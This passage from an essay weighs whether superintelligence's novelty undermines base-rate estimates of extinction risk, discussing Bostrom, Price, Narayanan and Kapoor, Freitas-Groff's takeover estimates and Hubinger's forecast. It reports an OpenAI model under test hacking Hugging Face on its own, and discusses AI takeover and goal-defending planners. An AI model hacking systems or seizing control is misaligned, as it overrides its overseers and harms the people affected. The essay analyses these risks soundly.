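where μ is the yearly risk. They cautiously took *Homo sapiens* to be 200,000 years old. If the risk were 1 in 14,000 a year, μt would be about 14.3, and the chance of lasting this long would be about 6 in 10 million. A natural risk that high is therefore almost out of the question. A risk of 1 in 87,000 would have given our ancestors about a 10% chance, so it is unlikely but possible.

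Anyone who can do this calculation belongs to a species that survived, so an observation selection effect could bias the result. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues have a good answer. If species like ours typically died out within 1,000 years, the few that lasted long enough to do science would mostly be those that developed it unusually fast, and their scientists would find a record of about 1,000 years behind them, not our 200,000. The answer fails only if science always takes nearly 200,000 years to develop. That assumption seems too rigid, since people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

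### A hazard with no past

Now suppose a new hazard appears this year and brings a 1% risk of extinction every year. Humanity would have only about an even chance of lasting another 69 years. But the hazard didn't exist during the past 200,000 years, so it had no effect on our ancestors' chance of surviving them. Their survival is therefore not evidence for or against such a hazard appearing now.

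Neanderthals could have made the same calculation shortly before modern humans spread across Europe, and the result would have been just as reassuring. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that our own lineage probably drove some of its relatives to extinction. They also say that their limit does not apply to nuclear weapons or artificial general intelligence, which earlier people never faced.

A precedent can make an alarming hazard look much safer. Some people have worried that particle accelerators might create a black hole or cause space to collapse. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, points out that natural cosmic ray collisions concentrate far more energy than those in accelerators. If such collisions could destroy planets, they should have done so already. He adds that something other than energy might matter, and that an experiment could combine the relevant conditions in a new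 way.

A similar argument that superintelligence is safe would need an equivalent of cosmic rays, something comparable that people have already survived. People have lived among bacteria throughout human history. Even if Slijepcevic is right that bacteria are intelligent, that experience would be reassuring about superintelligence only if they shared whatever would make it dangerous, and bacteria can't plan how to get round people who stand in their way.

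### What Bostrom and Price infer

In 2003 Bostrom warned against extrapolating from earlier technologies, but he still thought the safest course was to build a superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could protect people from other dangers, such as nanotechnology weapons. He gave no probability of disaster.

The year before, in *Existential Risks*, Bostrom wrote that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%. He defined an existential disaster as any event that wipes out Earth's intelligent life or permanently cripples its potential, so the figure includes nuclear war and engineered viruses as well as badly programmed superintelligence. He called the estimate his subjective opinion and did not derive it from the novelty of superintelligence.

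Price reasons similarly. He sees "no compelling grounds for confidence" that people would come through the transition in reasonable shape, and he thinks this lack is cause for concern. Novelty gives his view some support, because it removes the most obvious grounds for confidence, a record of having survived the same thing before. But there could be other grounds, such as thorough testing or a reliable way to switch the machine off, and whether Price is right depends on how good those are.

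Price also borrows Tallinn's comparison of AI precautions to wearing a seat belt. A belt is worth wearing even if an accident is unlikely, and even though belts occasionally make injuries worse. But people know roughly how often cars crash and how many lives belts save, and nobody has similar figures for superintelligence.

### The symmetry objection

If nothing like superintelligence has ever existed, the survival record is weaker evidence of safety, and comparisons with gorillas, invasive species and human evolution are weaker evidence of danger for the same reason. Bostrom's 2003 warning against assuming that artificial minds would resemble animal minds applies to his later comparison with gorillas. Someone who dismisses every reassuring precedent because superintelligence is new cannot consistently argue that it is dangerous because cleverer species have usually prevailed.

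The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the point to both sides. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), published by AI as Normal Technology, they call extinction caused by AI "an event like no other". Forecasters have tried to estimate its probability from animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can infer from these whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

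Precedents for either conclusion are easy to find. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander notes that people have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since they took up farming and none of them killed everyone, which suggests a risk of about 0%. He also says that about a dozen times, one humanlike species gave rise to a more intelligent one that wiped it out, which suggests a risk of about 100%. The second count is less certain than he makes it sound, because fossils from Kenya indicate that *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* lived in the same region for close to half a million years, and nobody knows why most of the earlier species disappeared. Alexander doesn't rely on either figure, but uses them to argue that choosing a base rate is as hard as any other way of thinking about the question.

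Someone who likes the gorilla comparison could say that superintelligence would be new in its origin and in how it copies itself, but would resemble early humans in the way that matters, because it would be the better planner. That position is reasonable, but it needs an argument that planning is what matters. An optimist can equally say that superintelligence would resemble earlier technologies in the way that matters, because people would design, test and sell it.

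The objection also doesn't affect some arguments for danger. Bostrom bases his claim that a paperclip machine would defend its goal on how any planner compares its options, so the claim doesn't depend on facts about animals. His reasoning doesn't show how likely anyone is to build such a machine.

### Whether uncertainty and high stakes are enough

People who favour caution can reply that they don't need precedents, because nobody knows what will happen and everyone's life may be at stake. Alexander was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who recommends "radical agnosticism" in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). Cowen argues that nobody foresaw what fire or the printing press would lead to, and that people were right to go ahead with both. He thinks every specific prediction about AI, including extinction, is unlikely to come true.

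Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. There is no base rate for such visits, but nobody would conclude from this that the ship must be harmless. Listing ninety-nine friendly reasons for the visit alongside one hostile reason wouldn't make the chance of hostility 1% either.

This is a convincing answer to Cowen, but the starship is alarming for reasons other than uncertainty. A ship that can travel between stars obviously has the power to do great harm, and readers know from human history what has happened when powerful strangers arrived. A newly discovered beetle is also an unknown, but it alarms no one. The argument from uncertainty therefore needs some positive reason to think that the new thing could be catastrophic. Bostrom and Price give one, the power that intelligence can bring, but their main evidence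 for it is the human case, so the argument again depends on precedents.

Without such a reason, the argument would justify caution about almost anything new, including fire when people first used it. Bostrom says that even a 1% chance of existential disaster would deserve very serious attention. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this kind of arithmetic could justify drastic measures, such as stopping AI development, based on a probability that nobody can support. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, any probability above zero would justify such measures. They compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of heaven makes it rational to believe in God.

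Caution can also do harm, and weighing that harm against the benefits requires probabilities. Suppose that delaying superintelligence by a year would lead to a million deaths, because cures for some diseases would arrive a year later. Counting only people now alive, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. That is a small reduction, and many people who worry about AI would expect a well-used year to achieve it. But the novelty of superintelligence isn't enough to establish whether a year would do so. Precautions that do little harm, such as testing a model before release, are much easier to justify this way than those that do a lot.

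Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader commenting on their essay points out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader adds that policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high, which seems fair.

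### What a continuity view would change

If superintelligence would be continuous with things that already exist, partial precedents become usable again. Domestication raises the question of who controls which systems multiply, and symbiosis raises the question of whether people and machines would depend on each other. Biological invasions suggest checking whether the newcomers would use the same resources as the residents. People can investigate these questions without deciding whether superintelligence resembles any of the precedents overall.

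Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, uses precedents to estimate the risk numerically. The table gives some of the estimates for a fifty-year period.

| Precedent | What the figure measures | Weighted average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species, including humans and invasive mammals on islands | Share of other species that go extinct as a result | 6.7% | 0–67% |
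| Inventions that seemed threatening | Chance that one causes human extinction | 3.9% | 0.6–6.3% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that one kills everyone | 0.07% | 0–0.1% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% | 0–0.06% |

No invention has caused human extinction, so the figure for inventions depends on a statistical assumption. In effect, the method adds half an extinction to the number observed and one to the number of inventions. With no extinctions, seven threatening inventions would give 0.5/8, or about 6%, while 81 would give 0.5/82, or about 0.6%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how many past inventions one counts as threatening.

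Freitas-Groff combines the precedents in different ways and gets starting estimates for extinction by 2070 that range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The estimates for AI taking control of resources that people now have are much higher, between 5% and 60%. The extinction range is too wide to settle much, but it shows that the disagreement comes from how much weight people give to what humans did to other animals, with more weight leading to a higher estimate. Continuity doesn't make superintelligence safe, as the case of the birds on those islands shows.

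If later systems will be more capable versions of current ones, the behaviour of current systems, good or bad, is also early evidence about them. For example, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), in July 2026 an OpenAI model under test hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, on its own. We can't learn much from such behaviour if superintelligence would be a different kind of thing.

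The risk may depend even more on how quickly superintelligence arrives than on whether it is new in kind. Bostrom argues that trial and error is useless against existential risks, because nobody gets a second try. But a new kind of machine could arrive gradually, and its weaker predecessors might fail in ways that people could survive and learn from. A sudden jump would leave few such failures to study.

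### Hubinger's estimate

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, wrote that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans was ">10% within the next decade". If the risk were the same each year, 10% in a decade would be about 1 in 95 a year, roughly 150 times the natural risk that the survival record rules out. The survival record doesn't contradict his estimate, because he was writing about a new hazard. In the same post, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* (2026), he called the risk from present models low and said he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself.

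Insurers get figures like his by counting accidents, but nobody has watched a hundred civilisations build superintelligence and seen ten of them die out. Even estimates of the risk of a large asteroid impact have a firmer basis, since astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that people inside an AI lab can use a figure of 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

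Other well-informed people give very different estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a forecasting tournament in late 2022 in which the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median specialist in forecasting put it at 0.38%. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. A forecaster's past record can't settle who is right either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who are equally good except that one never gives any event a chance below 1%. By one standard scoring method, it would take about a hundred million predictions to show reliably which was better.

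A judgement can still be worth listening to, especially from someone whose job is to find out whether AI systems can be made safe. Hubinger's reason for his was that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence (making its goals safe for people) and was not clearly on track to find one. Other people can examine that reason, whatever they think of his number. If researchers found a plan he trusted, he would presumably lower his estimate, even though nobody would have observed a new case.
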